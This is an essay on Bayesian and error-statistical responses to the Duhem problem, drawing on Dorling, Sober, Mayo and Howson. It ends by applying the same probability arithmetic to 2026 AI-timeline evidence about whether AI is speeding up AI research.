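In the balcony and lunar cases, the Bayes factor on T did not depend on P(T). The same holds whenever T and A are independent and E refutes their conjunction, because the factor then depends only on the likelihoods and the prior for A. People who agree on those must therefore multiply their odds on T by the same factor, however much they disagree about T. In the next table, four people give A a prior of 0.6 and agree that all the rivals predict the result, so each has a factor of 0.4.

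| T, prior | Odds on T, before and after | T, posterior | A, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 → 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 9 → 3.6 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 99 → 39.6 | 0.975 | 0.015 |
| 0.999 | 999 → 399.6 | 0.9975 | 0.0015 |

The undecided person's confidence in T falls by 21 percentage points, and the most confident person's falls by a sixth of a point. But the most confident person's probability that T is false has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400, which is a large change for a decision that depends on how likely she is to be wrong. For example, if she was willing to bet on T at 999 to 1 before, she should now refuse odds longer than 400 to 1.

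Dorling illustrates this with two falls in probability. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 looks minor and one from 0.75 to 0.25 looks severe, although the probability of being wrong triples in both. The illustration overstates the similarity, because the second fall needs stronger evidence. It cuts the odds to 11 per cent of their earlier value, while the first cuts them to 30 per cent. Evidence that takes one person from 0.95 to 0.85 would take another from 0.75 to 0.47.

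A high prior for T does lower the probability of A. As the last column shows, the person who was undecided about T leaves A at 0.43, while the most confident person practically abandons it. She is entitled to do this, but she should then be willing to bet at more than 600 to 1 that a separate check will find something wrong with A, and she cannot keep T if the check finds nothing wrong.

If T and A are not independent, a believer in T may be able to lose less confidence in it after a failed prediction. The effect on T then depends on the probability of A *if T is true*, which she may think is low. If she puts it at 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the likelihoods are still equal, her odds on T are multiplied by 0.7 instead of 0.4. But she must have held this view before she saw the result, and she must accept that a success would have supported T less. In the lunar case, a successful prediction multiplied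 the odds on Newton's theory by about 30 with A at 0.6, but would have multiplied them by only about 9.5 with A at 0.3.

### Repeated failures

A theory that remains probable after one failed prediction may not remain so after several. Suppose T has a prior of 0.9 and fails repeatedly, each time in combination with a new auxiliary that has a prior of 0.6 and is independent of everything else. The auxiliaries need to be new because T and A stop being independent once they have failed together.

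How fast T declines depends on whether the rivals predict the failures, and also on whether it is the same rival each time.

| Failures | All rivals predict every failure | The same 1/50 of rivals predicts every failure | A different 1/50 predicts each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
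| 6 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

If all the rivals predict every failure, each failure multiplies the odds on T by 0.4, and after three failures T is more likely false than true.

The middle column starts like the lunar case. The rivals that predict the failures start with a probability of 0.002, which is 1/50 of the 0.1 probability that T is false. T accounts for a failure only if the auxiliary is false, which has a probability of 0.4, while these rivals account for it either way. Each failure therefore multiplies their odds against T by 1/0.4, or 2.5. They are so improbable at first that the probability of T barely changes over the first few failures. But after four failures they make up 44 per cent of the probability that T is false, so the fifth multiplies the odds on T by 0.6, whereas the first multiplied them by 0.97. After seven they are more probable than T.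 Someone who kept using the first failure's factor of 0.97 would still give T a probability of 0.88 after eight failures, when it should be 0.22.

In the last column 0.88 is the right answer, because no rival explains more than one failure. This is when a theory can withstand the long run of refutations that Dorling described in 1979. So a defender of T who dismisses each failure separately because hardly any rival explains it may be right each time but wrong about the series, and she also has to ask whether one rival explains all the failures.

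She may not be able to name that rival. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, discusses theories nobody had thought of when they assigned their priors. One proposal is to count such a theory as part of not-T from the start. Hartmann finds this unsatisfactory because it gives the new theory no probability of its own, and not-T may contain many other unknown theories. An astronomer in 1860 could reserve some probability for "a better theory of gravity", but she could not work out what general relativity implied for Mercury. The decline in the middle column may therefore come all at once, when someone proposes the rival and calculates that it would have predicted the old failures.

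The fixed prior of 0.6 is also a simplification. Someone who has blamed the auxiliary six times in a row has reason to doubt the seventh auxiliary before testing it, at least if it is of the same kind. A further failure then lowers the probability of T less, but a success also raises it less. The theory becomes harder to refute because the tests have become less informative.

### Comparing hypotheses without priors

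If the Bayes factor on T does not depend on the prior for T, it may seem possible to do without priors altogether. Sober (2004) tries to do so in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*. He relies on the law of likelihood, under which a result favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

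Sober's opponents are holists, who say that evidence against T and A together can never bear on T differently from how it bears on A. He answers them with the example of a medical test. A man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two companies made the kit. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without. Here T is the hypothesis that Newman does not have tuberculosis, and A is the assumption that the kit came from the company in Madison rather than the one in Middleton. If T and A are both true, the probability of a negative result is 0.998. The table shows the probability of his positive result for each combination of T and A being true or false.

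| | Madison kit (A) | Middleton kit (not-A) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuberculosis (T) | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Tuberculosis (not-T) | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The result favours tuberculosis by a factor of about 500 if the doctor used the Madison kit and 198 if he used the Middleton kit. It favours Madison very slightly if Newman is ill, and Middleton by 5 to 2 if he is well. The evidence therefore bears heavily on T and hardly at all on A, even though neither has been assigned a prior.

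Usually a doctor knows which kit she has but is not certain of its error rates. Sober shows that Newman's result hardly changes her estimates of them either. If it is a false positive, the Madison kit has now produced three false positives among 1,001 healthy people instead of two among 1,000. The result would matter much more if the company had tried the kit on only 20 people. Sober compares the company's trials to Galileo's checks of his telescope on the flags of approaching ships and the inscriptions on distant buildings before he pointed it at Jupiter. Earlier tests of this kind play the same role as a high prior for A in a Bayesian calculation, with the advantage that other people can inspect them.

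The method also applies when T and A together rule out the result completely. In the lunar case, the result counted against A whether or not Newton's theory was true, but against Newton's theory only if A was true, so the likelihoods alone favor blaming A.

But the figure of 1/50 also depends on priors, because the likelihood of "not-T" is an average over all the rivals, weighted by how probable each would be if T were false. Sober sees no objective way to choose such weights for the alternatives to Newton's theory, and writes that "the problem with priors often recurs as a problem for likelihoods". Suppose another astronomer also gives Newton's theory 0.9 but assigns half of the remaining 0.1 to theories that predict the acceleration. Her *r* is then 1/2, and the result lowers her probability for T to 0.84 instead of 0.897. Two people who give T the same prior can therefore disagree about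 the Bayes factor, because they disagree about what would be true if T were false.

Sober avoids this by comparing T with one specific rival at a time. The tuberculosis example suits this method unusually well, because Newman either has the disease or does not, and each combination fixes a definite probability for the result. Some hypotheses do not fix a definite probability, such as the claim that two quantities are related by some straight line or other. For these he uses a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which rewards a hypothesis for fitting the data and penalizes it for each number scientists must adjust to get that fit. He suggests that biologists could use it to score combinations of an evolutionary tree and a model of how DNA changes. One tree might score better whichever model they used, even if the scores did not show which model was right.

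In some cases the likelihoods are equal. Sober borrows an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which the measured angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. Either space is curved, or space is flat and some universal force distorts every measuring instrument. Both explain the measurement equally well, so the second bracket of the ratio is 1, and any preference for curved space must rest on other grounds. Sober concedes that the holists are right about such cases but thinks they are rare in science. Every case that meets Strevens's conditions exactly is of this kind, which is why Strevens needs priors and Sober's method favors neither explanation.

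A likelihood ratio also does not show what to believe. If Newman comes from a population in which one person in 10,000 has tuberculosis, his probability of having it after a positive result is still only 2 to 5 per cent, depending on the kit, so the result strongly favours a hypothesis that is probably false. Sober does not claim otherwise, since the law of likelihood only compares hypotheses and has no rule for accepting them.

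It also does not help scientists decide which hypotheses to invent. Sober thinks Adams and Le Verrier were sensible to propose a new planet rather than a new theory of gravity, because a new theory would also have had to match everything else that Newton's explained. But he does not think a philosophical account of evidence should have given Le Verrier a reason not to propose another planet to explain Mercury's orbit, since nothing in the data showed that the theory was at fault this time.

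## What entitles anyone to the probabilities used

Every verdict so far has depended on probabilities that someone supplied, such as 0.9 for Newton's theory or 1/50 for the share of its rivals that could explain the Moon's acceleration. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that these numbers entirely determine the verdicts. She compares Dorling's calculation to a homework assignment in which the student already knows which hypothesis scientists blamed and must find probabilities that yield that answer.

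### Running the calculation in reverse

Swapping the priors and likelihoods of T and A in Dorling's lunar example gives T a prior of 0.6 and A a prior of 0.9. Their posterior probabilities are then 0.003 for T and 0.897 for A. The arithmetic is as valid as before, but the blame now falls on Newton's theory. Mayo concludes that the calculation describes what a person believes and does not show where the error lies.

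Mayo also makes the point without numbers. Suppose there is a great deal of evidence for T, hardly more evidence for A than against it, and no plausible explanation of E unless A is false. Anyone would then suspect A, whatever their philosophy of probability. Dorling's version puts "the astronomer believes that" in front of each of these statements. It then follows that the astronomer will blame A, but not that the astronomer is right to do so. Mayo wrote in 1996 that the Duhem problem "just returns" as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

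Swapping the priors alone does not produce the reversal, though, since it still left A with most of the blame. To put most of the blame on T, one must also claim that rival theories of gravity could easily yield the acceleration and that a disturbance in the Earth's rotation could hardly produce it. Astronomers in the 1860s could check much of this by calculation, so they were not free to choose the likelihoods.

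Mayo replies that calculation covers only the known rivals, while the probability of E if T is false also depends on the unknown ones. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wanted to use Bayes' theorem to explain how scientists choose theories, called this quantity "utterly intractable" because estimating it would mean predicting the future of science. Dorling also asks what odds a non-Newtonian would have offered on the observed figure before anyone had discovered the effect. Mayo has no idea how to answer, and she doubts that the answer matters to a scientist who already knows the figure.

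She also doubts the prior of 0.9 for T. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended fairly low priors for the hypotheses under discussion, to leave room for ones nobody has considered. But the lunar result depends less on the high prior than her criticism suggests. Suppose T starts at only 0.5, and theories that could explain the acceleration have a fifth of the rivals' probability instead of a fiftieth. T then falls to 0.43, and A falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The astronomer still blames A, but is no longer confident in any theory.

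Mayo's best point is that failing to rule out an error in A is different from showing that A is false. If the evidence for A was only modest, astronomers could not rule out an error in A, so they were not entitled to reject T. But that modest evidence did not give them positive grounds for rejecting A either. Dorling's figures imply that an astronomer should have been 99.7 per cent sure that something was disturbing the Earth's rotation, decades before anyone conclusively demonstrated it. She would have been right, but Mayo would say that her evidence did not yet justify that confidence.

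### Severe tests

Mayo's alternative, which she calls error statistics, uses probability to measure how reliable a test is instead of how believable a hypothesis is. A hypothesis passes a *severe test* when the result fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

Her example is a study that compares lung cancer rates in people exposed to some substance and people not exposed to it. The exposed group has more cases, and an excess that large would occur only 1 per cent of the time if the substance were harmless, so the claim that the substance raises the risk has passed a severe test. The 1 per cent describes the test and is not the probability that the substance is harmless.

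Suppose the study finds no excess. A researcher convinced of the danger searches the records, discovers that the exposed group took more vitamins, and suggests that the vitamins cancelled out the harm. His theory and this new auxiliary fit the data, but they have not passed a severe test, because someone who looks for a compensating factor has a good chance of finding one even if the substance is harmless. He might instead look for another disease that is more common in the exposed group. If he checks 20 unrelated diseases, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, he has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

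To blame A, then, scientists must severely test the claim that A is false, and their opinion of T should play no part in the test. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take the patient apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor can still test for strep throat or scan for a brain tumour without listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms.

Gershman describes a case from the 1920s that fits her account well. Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen, a sign that bombarded atoms were giving off charged particles. Ernest Rutherford's assistants, in a similar experiment, saw none. James Chadwick found that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes just as often when no particles could have been present. His check showed that the observers were unreliable, and it did not depend on anyone's view about the atoms.

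Mayo also argues that Dorling's procedure is unreliable because it makes A too easy to blame even when A is true. How easily A is blamed depends on the anomaly. Most of the rivals in the lunar example imply no lasting acceleration. Suppose that the Moon had shown none, that theories predicting this had accounted for 49/50 of the rivals' probability, and that the result had a probability of 1/20 if A was false. T would then have fallen from 0.9 to 0.23, and A would have risen from 0.6 to 0.75. An astronomer who blamed the assumption about the tides in the real case would therefore have blamed Newton's theory in this one, provided that she had judged the rivals correctly.

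### Saving Newton after the 1919 eclipse

Mayo's main historical example is a dispute about the bending of starlight. Einstein's theory implied that light passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as Newton's law implied. During the solar eclipse of May 1919, Arthur Eddington and others photographed stars near the Sun and found a deflection close to Einstein's value. Here T is Newton's law of gravitation, A is the assumption that nothing except gravity bent the light noticeably, and E is the larger deflection.

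Even staunch Newtonians soon accepted that the deflection was real, but many did not accept that the law was wrong. At a meeting to discuss the results, Ludwik Silberstein pointed to a portrait of Newton and said they owed it to Newton to proceed very carefully. Over about three years, defenders of Newton proposed one disturbing factor after another, including the Sun's corona and the ether, a medium that many physicists thought filled space. A scientist named Anderson suggested that air cooling in the Moon's shadow had acted as a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a sharp drop in temperature that nobody observed, and that the effect would have been far too small under other conditions too. The other proposals failed in similar ways, because the factor was either too weak or, if strong enough to bend the light, would have had other effects that conflicted with observations.

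One of the defenders was the physicist Oliver Lodge, a spiritualist who believed he could communicate with his dead son Raymond through the ether. Mayo says Lodge could well have held beliefs that, on a Bayesian account, would make him practically certain that A was false. But his colleagues did not treat the strength of his belief as evidence. She also argues that the Newtonians did not think the deflection itself was strong evidence of a disturbing factor, because otherwise they would not have gone to such lengths to find one.

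The Bayesian account supports Newtonians less than this suggests, because a rival theory had predicted the observed deflection. Suppose that a physicist gives T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, assigns half of the remaining 0.1 to Einstein's theory, and thinks that an unknown factor would have had a 1/20 chance of producing the observed deflection. If no other rival predicts that deflection, T falls to 0.36 and A stays at 0.6. Lodge could remain confident in Newton's theory only if he started with a much higher prior. If he gave it 0.999 and Einstein's theory the rest, he would end with 0.97 for Newton's theory and be 97 per cent sure that something else had bent the light.

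That last figure gives Lodge a good reason to look for the disturbing factor. If investigators ruled out factors carrying 99 per cent of the probability he had given to such factors, his probability for Newton would drop to 0.25. So the long search makes sense in Bayesian terms as well. However, the probability calculus is compatible with Lodge reserving most of that probability for factors nobody has yet thought of, which no investigation could rule out. Mayo's rule is stricter, because under it he has to name a factor and show that it could have produced the deflection.

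The same eclipse also produced an anomaly for Einstein, because one set of photographs from Sobral in Brazil gave roughly the Newtonian value. Eddington and others blamed the equipment, arguing that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. The Sobral team had noted a "serious change of focus" when they developed four of the plates at three in the morning after the eclipse. To measure the deflection, astronomers needed to know the change of focus between these plates and comparison photographs to within 0.03 millimetres, but they did not know it that precisely. The Newtonians had strong reason to defend the plates, and Eddington's belief in Einstein made them more suspicious, but they could not fault the argument because it relied on accepted principles for analysing such photographs.

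### Howson's reply

Dorling had claimed less than Mayo demands. He said he had shown that probability theory puts rational constraints on how scientists *change* their beliefs, and he admitted that his solution to the Duhem problem depends on treating probabilities as personal. In *A Logic of Induction*, Howson (1997) defends this position by dividing Mayo's charge into a historical part and a normative part. In historical studies, the priors are meant to represent what people actually believed, so one can dispute them with historical evidence. On the normative side, Howson agrees that the theory does not determine the priors but denies that this is a serious defect.

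For Howson, probability theory is a logic of consistency. Suppose someone gives T a probability of 0.7 and not-T a probability of 0.5. She should think £0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if T is true, and £0.50 a fair price for one that pays £1 if T is false. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and pay £1 whether or not T is true, so she would lose £0.20 by buying them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to a guaranteed loss of this kind. The loss shows that her two beliefs are inconsistent, but not which one to change.

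Howson also doubts that any rule could supply the right priors. The obvious rule is to spread one's confidence evenly when one knows nothing, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. If all these ratios are equally likely, the probability that there is more than twice as much wine as water is 3/8. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. If all values of that ratio are equally likely instead, the probability that it is below 1/2, which again means more than twice as much wine as water, is 1/16. Howson reviews more sophisticated rules by Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes and thinks that they fail too, partly because they depend on arbitrary choices.

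He then attacks severe testing with a medical example of his own. In a population where 999 people in 1,000 have a disease, a test for it is never positive for a healthy person and misses 5 per cent of those who are ill. Out of 100,000 people, the 100 who are healthy all test negative, but so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are ill. When someone tests negative, the hypothesis that he is healthy has passed a severe test, because the test detects 95 per cent of cases. Yet 98 per cent of the people who test negative are ill. Severity measures how likely a false hypothesis is to pass. People usually want to know the chance that a hypothesis that has passed is false, which they cannot calculate without a prior.

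Mayo can answer that the example does not count against error statistics, because she allows probabilities for hypotheses whose truth depends on a random experiment, such as picking a patient from this population. Theories of gravity are different, because nobody picks them at random from a collection in which a known share are true. But the example still shows that a good test is not always enough to make a hypothesis believable, and Mayo does not replace the prior with another way of deciding when it is.

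Howson admits that a Bayesian with strange enough priors can consistently doubt that a bomb brought down Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, a doubt most people would consider irrational. He pleads "guilty as charged" and says that someone who reasons soundly from bizarre premises is better described as mad than as irrational. He thereby concedes much of what Mayo wanted to establish.

### Whether shared evidence brings people together

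Some Bayesians hope that priors stop mattering as evidence accumulates. Suppose two people give T priors of 0.9 and 0.01, and agree that each of a series of results is twice as likely if T is true. After ten results, their probabilities for T are 0.9999 and 0.91. General theorems extend this idea. Howson describes one that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If two people start by giving zero probability to the same events, then "with probability one" the difference between their posteriors shrinks towards zero as they make more observations.

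The condition about zero probabilities is demanding, because no evidence can move someone who starts at exactly zero. Shaffer (2008) argues that people converge only if an important set of their beliefs about what is possible is identical. He thinks broad groups have probably never met this requirement, so any actual convergence happens only within narrow groups.

Howson himself warns against relying on these convergence theorems. They describe what happens in the limit and don't show how close two people will be after any particular amount of evidence. And "with probability one" means only that each person is certain in advance that they will converge, which does not guarantee that they will.

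The Duhem problem can also prevent shared evidence from bringing people's probabilities together. Suppose two people test T repeatedly with the same instrument, where A is the assumption that it works and a faulty instrument always reads against T. One assigns probability 0.9 to T and 0.6 to A, and the other assigns 0.6 to T and 0.9 to A. After one bad reading, their probabilities for T are 0.78 and 0.13. A hundred more bad readings leave these unchanged, because every combination of T and A that survives the first reading predicts all the later ones. The two people agree completely about what the instrument will show next, which is the only kind of agreement the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees.

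Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version that also covers theories, but it requires observations that would eventually distinguish between any two possibilities. The two people with the instrument lack such observations, and more readings will not help them. They need a different kind of test, such as measuring something whose value they already know. Earman discussed results like Gaifman and Snir's at length, as did Hellman later in *Bayes and Beyond*.

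### Reasonable constraints that nobody can prove

Earman called Dorling's analysis a "highly qualified success" and found it an illuminating way to represent the problem. But according to Mayo, he agreed with her that it does not solve the problem. Worrall made similar criticisms in 1993. Their shared complaint is that the inputs are not objective enough. Scientists wanted to know whether they were right to trust T more than A, but the calculation starts by assuming that they do trust T more.

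*Beyond Bayesianism*, a reply to Hellman, argues that objective priors would not be enough to explain why scientists generally do well when they shift blame from a well-confirmed theory to its auxiliaries. A good account of scientific method should explain this, and to do so it would also need a reason to think that priors will generally fall in the range where shifting the blame is justified.

Strevens takes a middle position, holding that some constraints on priors are reasonable even though nobody can prove them. Someone who gives even odds that ravens will stop being black in the year 3000 breaks no rule of probability, but it would be odd to treat her priors as just as good as anyone else's. In a Duhem problem, a similar constraint might forbid near-certainty about a theory that has survived few tests, or require giving some probability to rivals that nobody has thought of. It would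 also count against a physicist who was confident in the ether because he wanted to speak to his son.

Such constraints are too loose to decide between a prior of 0.6 and one of 0.9. That matters less if the verdict is the same for both, as it was for the Moon. If the verdict changes within the range of reasonable priors, the result does not yet show whether to blame the core hypothesis or an auxiliary. Mayo would reach the same conclusion without using priors.

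### What scientists know about each assumption

Dietrich and Honenberger point out that working scientists seldom face the purely logical form of the Duhem problem, because they usually know something about each assumption separately. One of their examples, taken from the philosopher Lindley Darden, comes from early genetics. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that crossing hybrid yellow mice gave a ratio of yellow to other colours of about 2.55 to 1, instead of the 3 to 1 that Mendel's theory predicted. He also could not produce any pure-breeding yellow mice.

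Cuénot suggested that egg and sperm cells carrying the factor for yellow avoid each other, which meant changing the theory. Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed a different change, that even apparently pure egg and sperm cells carry a hidden second factor. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little found an auxiliary that nobody had noticed, the assumption that all the offspring are equally likely to survive. If embryos with two yellow factors die, the pure yellow mice will be missing and the ratio will fall. Litters should also be smaller, and in Cuénot's crosses they were. Biologists could check this by counting the young, whether or not they accepted Mendel's theory.

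Separate trials can supply likelihoods too, as they did for Sober's tuberculosis kits. Dietrich and Honenberger give a similar example, in which a biologist tests two microscopes on 100 cells she knows are stained. A colleague who doubts her error rates can repeat the trials.

Nobody can run 100 trials on the rivals to a theory of gravity. Dietrich and Honenberger, drawing on Mayo, note that ingenious theorists can lengthen or shorten the list of rivals that would explain a result almost at will. A probability assigned to a separately tested auxiliary is therefore usually better supported than an estimate of how likely the result would be if T were false. This is awkward for Dorling's account, because its verdict in the lunar case depends heavily on how improbable the rivals make the result.

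Dietrich and Honenberger think that a good solution should use as many kinds of relevant information as possible. They agree with Mayo that scientists need separate tools for checking auxiliaries, but they also think Bayesian methods can combine almost any sort of evidence. The two approaches work well together here because a severe test of A is one of the best reasons a Bayesian can have for a high or low prior for A, and other people can examine that reason whatever they think of T.

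### When stubbornness follows from the calculation

People outside science also explain away results they dislike. Gershman applies his Bayesian account of stubbornness to a range of psychological experiments. The account requires a strong prior for T and a few auxiliaries that would each make the awkward result nearly certain.

In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about the same two fictional studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Gershman cites later work showing that Bayesians could also become more convinced if they suspected researchers of bias. A supporter who reads that the death penalty does not deter crime may become more confident that the researchers are biased, and so more confident that it does. The two groups made different assumptions about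 where the evidence came from.

Another experiment gave people good reason to discount some results. They chose between two mines that might contain gold or worthless rocks. Some were told that a tycoon would sometimes replace a mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks, but nobody knew when this was happening. With a tycoon, gold is weaker evidence about a mine than rocks are, and with a bandit it is stronger. The participants leaned towards optimism overall, but they shifted in the right direction, learning more from rocks when there was a tycoon than when there was a bandit.

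Gershman claims only that if people update correctly and have priors of this sort, they will be hard to persuade. He leaves open whether people who resist contrary evidence are rational in this way, since motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings. To test his account, researchers would have to measure the priors and likelihoods separately and then check whether the posteriors follow. Nobody had yet done this systematically for auxiliary hypotheses. In other studies that measured priors and likelihoods, people typically used both but gave too much weight to one or the other.

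Even if Gershman's account is right, it explains how people get from their priors to their conclusions but does not justify the priors. The people choosing mines were entitled to discount some results because the experimenters had told them about the tycoon or the bandit. He also describes a study in which some participants took an intelligence test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. They scored higher than people without the answers and predicted that they would do better on a later test too. He suggests they were already so confident in their ability that they dismissed the possibility that the answers had helped. If so, they may have updated correctly from what they believed about themselves, but their prediction was still wrong.

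## Two AI results worked through for short- and long-timeline camps

In autumn 2026, both timeline camps had something awkward to explain. In October, Google reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its AI research, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The short-timeline camp would probably have predicted a significant speedup. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859. Few people in the long-timeline camp had predicted that.

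The arithmetic used to divide blame for the failed prediction of the Moon's acceleration also works for these two results. Nobody has measured what either camp believes, so the probabilities are illustrative, except for a few forecasts by named people and groups.

### Timelines as probability distributions

When someone says her timeline is 2035, she usually means that she thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive before then as after. That year is the median of her probability distribution over the years in which it might arrive. Someone with a median of 2045 may still think there is a 10 per cent chance that it arrives before 2030.

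In the lunar case, T and A together made the observed acceleration impossible. A timeline makes almost nothing impossible, because it is vague about both the date and the path AI will take. A disappointing result can be improbable if the short-timeline view is right and still happen, so it lowers the view's probability without refuting it. The likelihood for "T true, A true" is therefore small but not zero in the calculations below.

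T also has to pick out part of the distribution. For the short-timeline camp, let T be the claim that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031. For the long-timeline camp, let T be the claim that it will arrive after 2046, if at all. The cut-offs are arbitrary. Both claims are false if it arrives in 2040, so evidence against one camp is not automatically evidence for the other.

### Google's report of no speed-up

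Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated from end to end, and that AI was automating some components of it while humans remained involved.

The report is awkward for short timelines because many of them depend on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further. A is the assumption that, if this loop is going to bring transformative AI by 2031, it would already be speeding up a leading lab enough to show in measures like Google's. E is the report, including the part about who writes the code.

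The rival explanation was available well before the result. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes observers who see the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, includes a slow scenario in which AI could do a lot of the work without changing the pace much. People hand AI the separable parts of their jobs, but Amdahl's law limits the benefit, because speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a research project and AI does it instantly, the project still takes 70 per cent as long as before, so it goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

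Suppose a member of the short-timeline camp gives T a prior of 0.8 and A a prior of 0.6, and treats them as independent. She thinks a report like Google's has a probability of 0.05 if both are true and 0.4 otherwise.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.103 |
| T true, A false | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.128 | 0.552 |
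| T false, A true | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.048 | 0.207 |
| T false, A false | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.032 | 0.138 |

T falls from 0.8 to 0.66, and A from 0.6 to 0.31. She still expects transformative AI by 2031, but her odds on T have fallen by more than half, from 4 to 1.9. The most likely explanation, at 0.55, is that transformative AI is coming by then but Google's measures did not show it yet. Because the last three likelihoods are equal, E affects T only through the pair, and Strevens's formula for results that fall short of a refutation gives the same answer.

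A sceptic who starts with T at 0.2 and accepts all her other figures ends with T at 0.11 and A at 0.55. He multiplies his odds on T by 0.475, as she does, because that factor does not depend on the prior for T. But he hardly needs to doubt the measures, because he already thought the loop was not about to take off and would expect a flat measure.

### Why someone might have doubted the measure

The believer's posterior depends heavily on how confident she was that a speed-up would show. If she gave A a prior of 0.95 instead of 0.6, her probability for T would fall to 0.40, and she could no longer think short timelines more likely than not.

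At least one writer had said in advance that measured productivity should change people's timelines, in a Redwood Research post titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models). The post treats surveys of staff and managers as one of the best current ways to measure the effect, but criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it did its own survey. Anyone who would shorten their timelines on learning of a large speed-up has to lengthen them, at least slightly, on learning that there isn't one.

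Others in the field did not expect much of a speed-up yet. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A lab could easily decide that such a small increase was not significant.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the overall pace of AI progress can lag so far behind what researchers experience. AI improves partly because companies train it with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model, the two matter equally, and methods improve at a rate that grows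 with the square root of labour. Doubling overall progress therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour at the start. It takes more later, because researchers find the easy ideas first, and she guesses about 10 times.

The model also works in reverse. Suppose AI has only doubled what each researcher gets done. Methods then improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). On Cotra's narrower estimate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, so this speeds up overall progress by between 20 and 30 per cent. A lab could double each researcher's output and still truthfully report no significant acceleration from end to end. Someone who believed this model before October had a good reason to give A less than 0.6. But the model also gives some support to the rival view, since it makes experiments a bottleneck that faster researchers cannot remove by themselves.

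Mowshowitz quotes another reason for doubt from the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued that AI progress appears to be accelerating only when one counts the more powerful models that companies have not released. Wildeford was talking about Anthropic, and his point is weaker against Google's report, because Google was assessing its own research and presumably knows what its unreleased models can do.

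### What came out in November

On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Faisal (2026), *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the company's recent models and the speed of their release. The company had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said humans would keep overseeing it.

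This is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with "no significant acceleration". A company can release models more often without improving them faster, and AI can matter a lot to some parts of the work without changing the overall pace. The two statements also had different purposes. One was part of a safety assessment, where a finding of rapid self-improvement would have raised alarm, and the other came from an executive explaining his company's success.

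Suppose the believer thinks Kavukcuoglu was twice as likely to say this if T is true and A is false as under any other combination. T then recovers from 0.66 to 0.78, nearly its starting value, and A falls further, to 0.20. If she thinks the head of an AI company would have said something like it anyway, the interview changes neither probability. Most of the recovery therefore depends on how far she trusts an executive's remark over his company's published assessment, and a factor of two seems generous.

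Better evidence came from another lab, Anthropic, where staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

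Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way.

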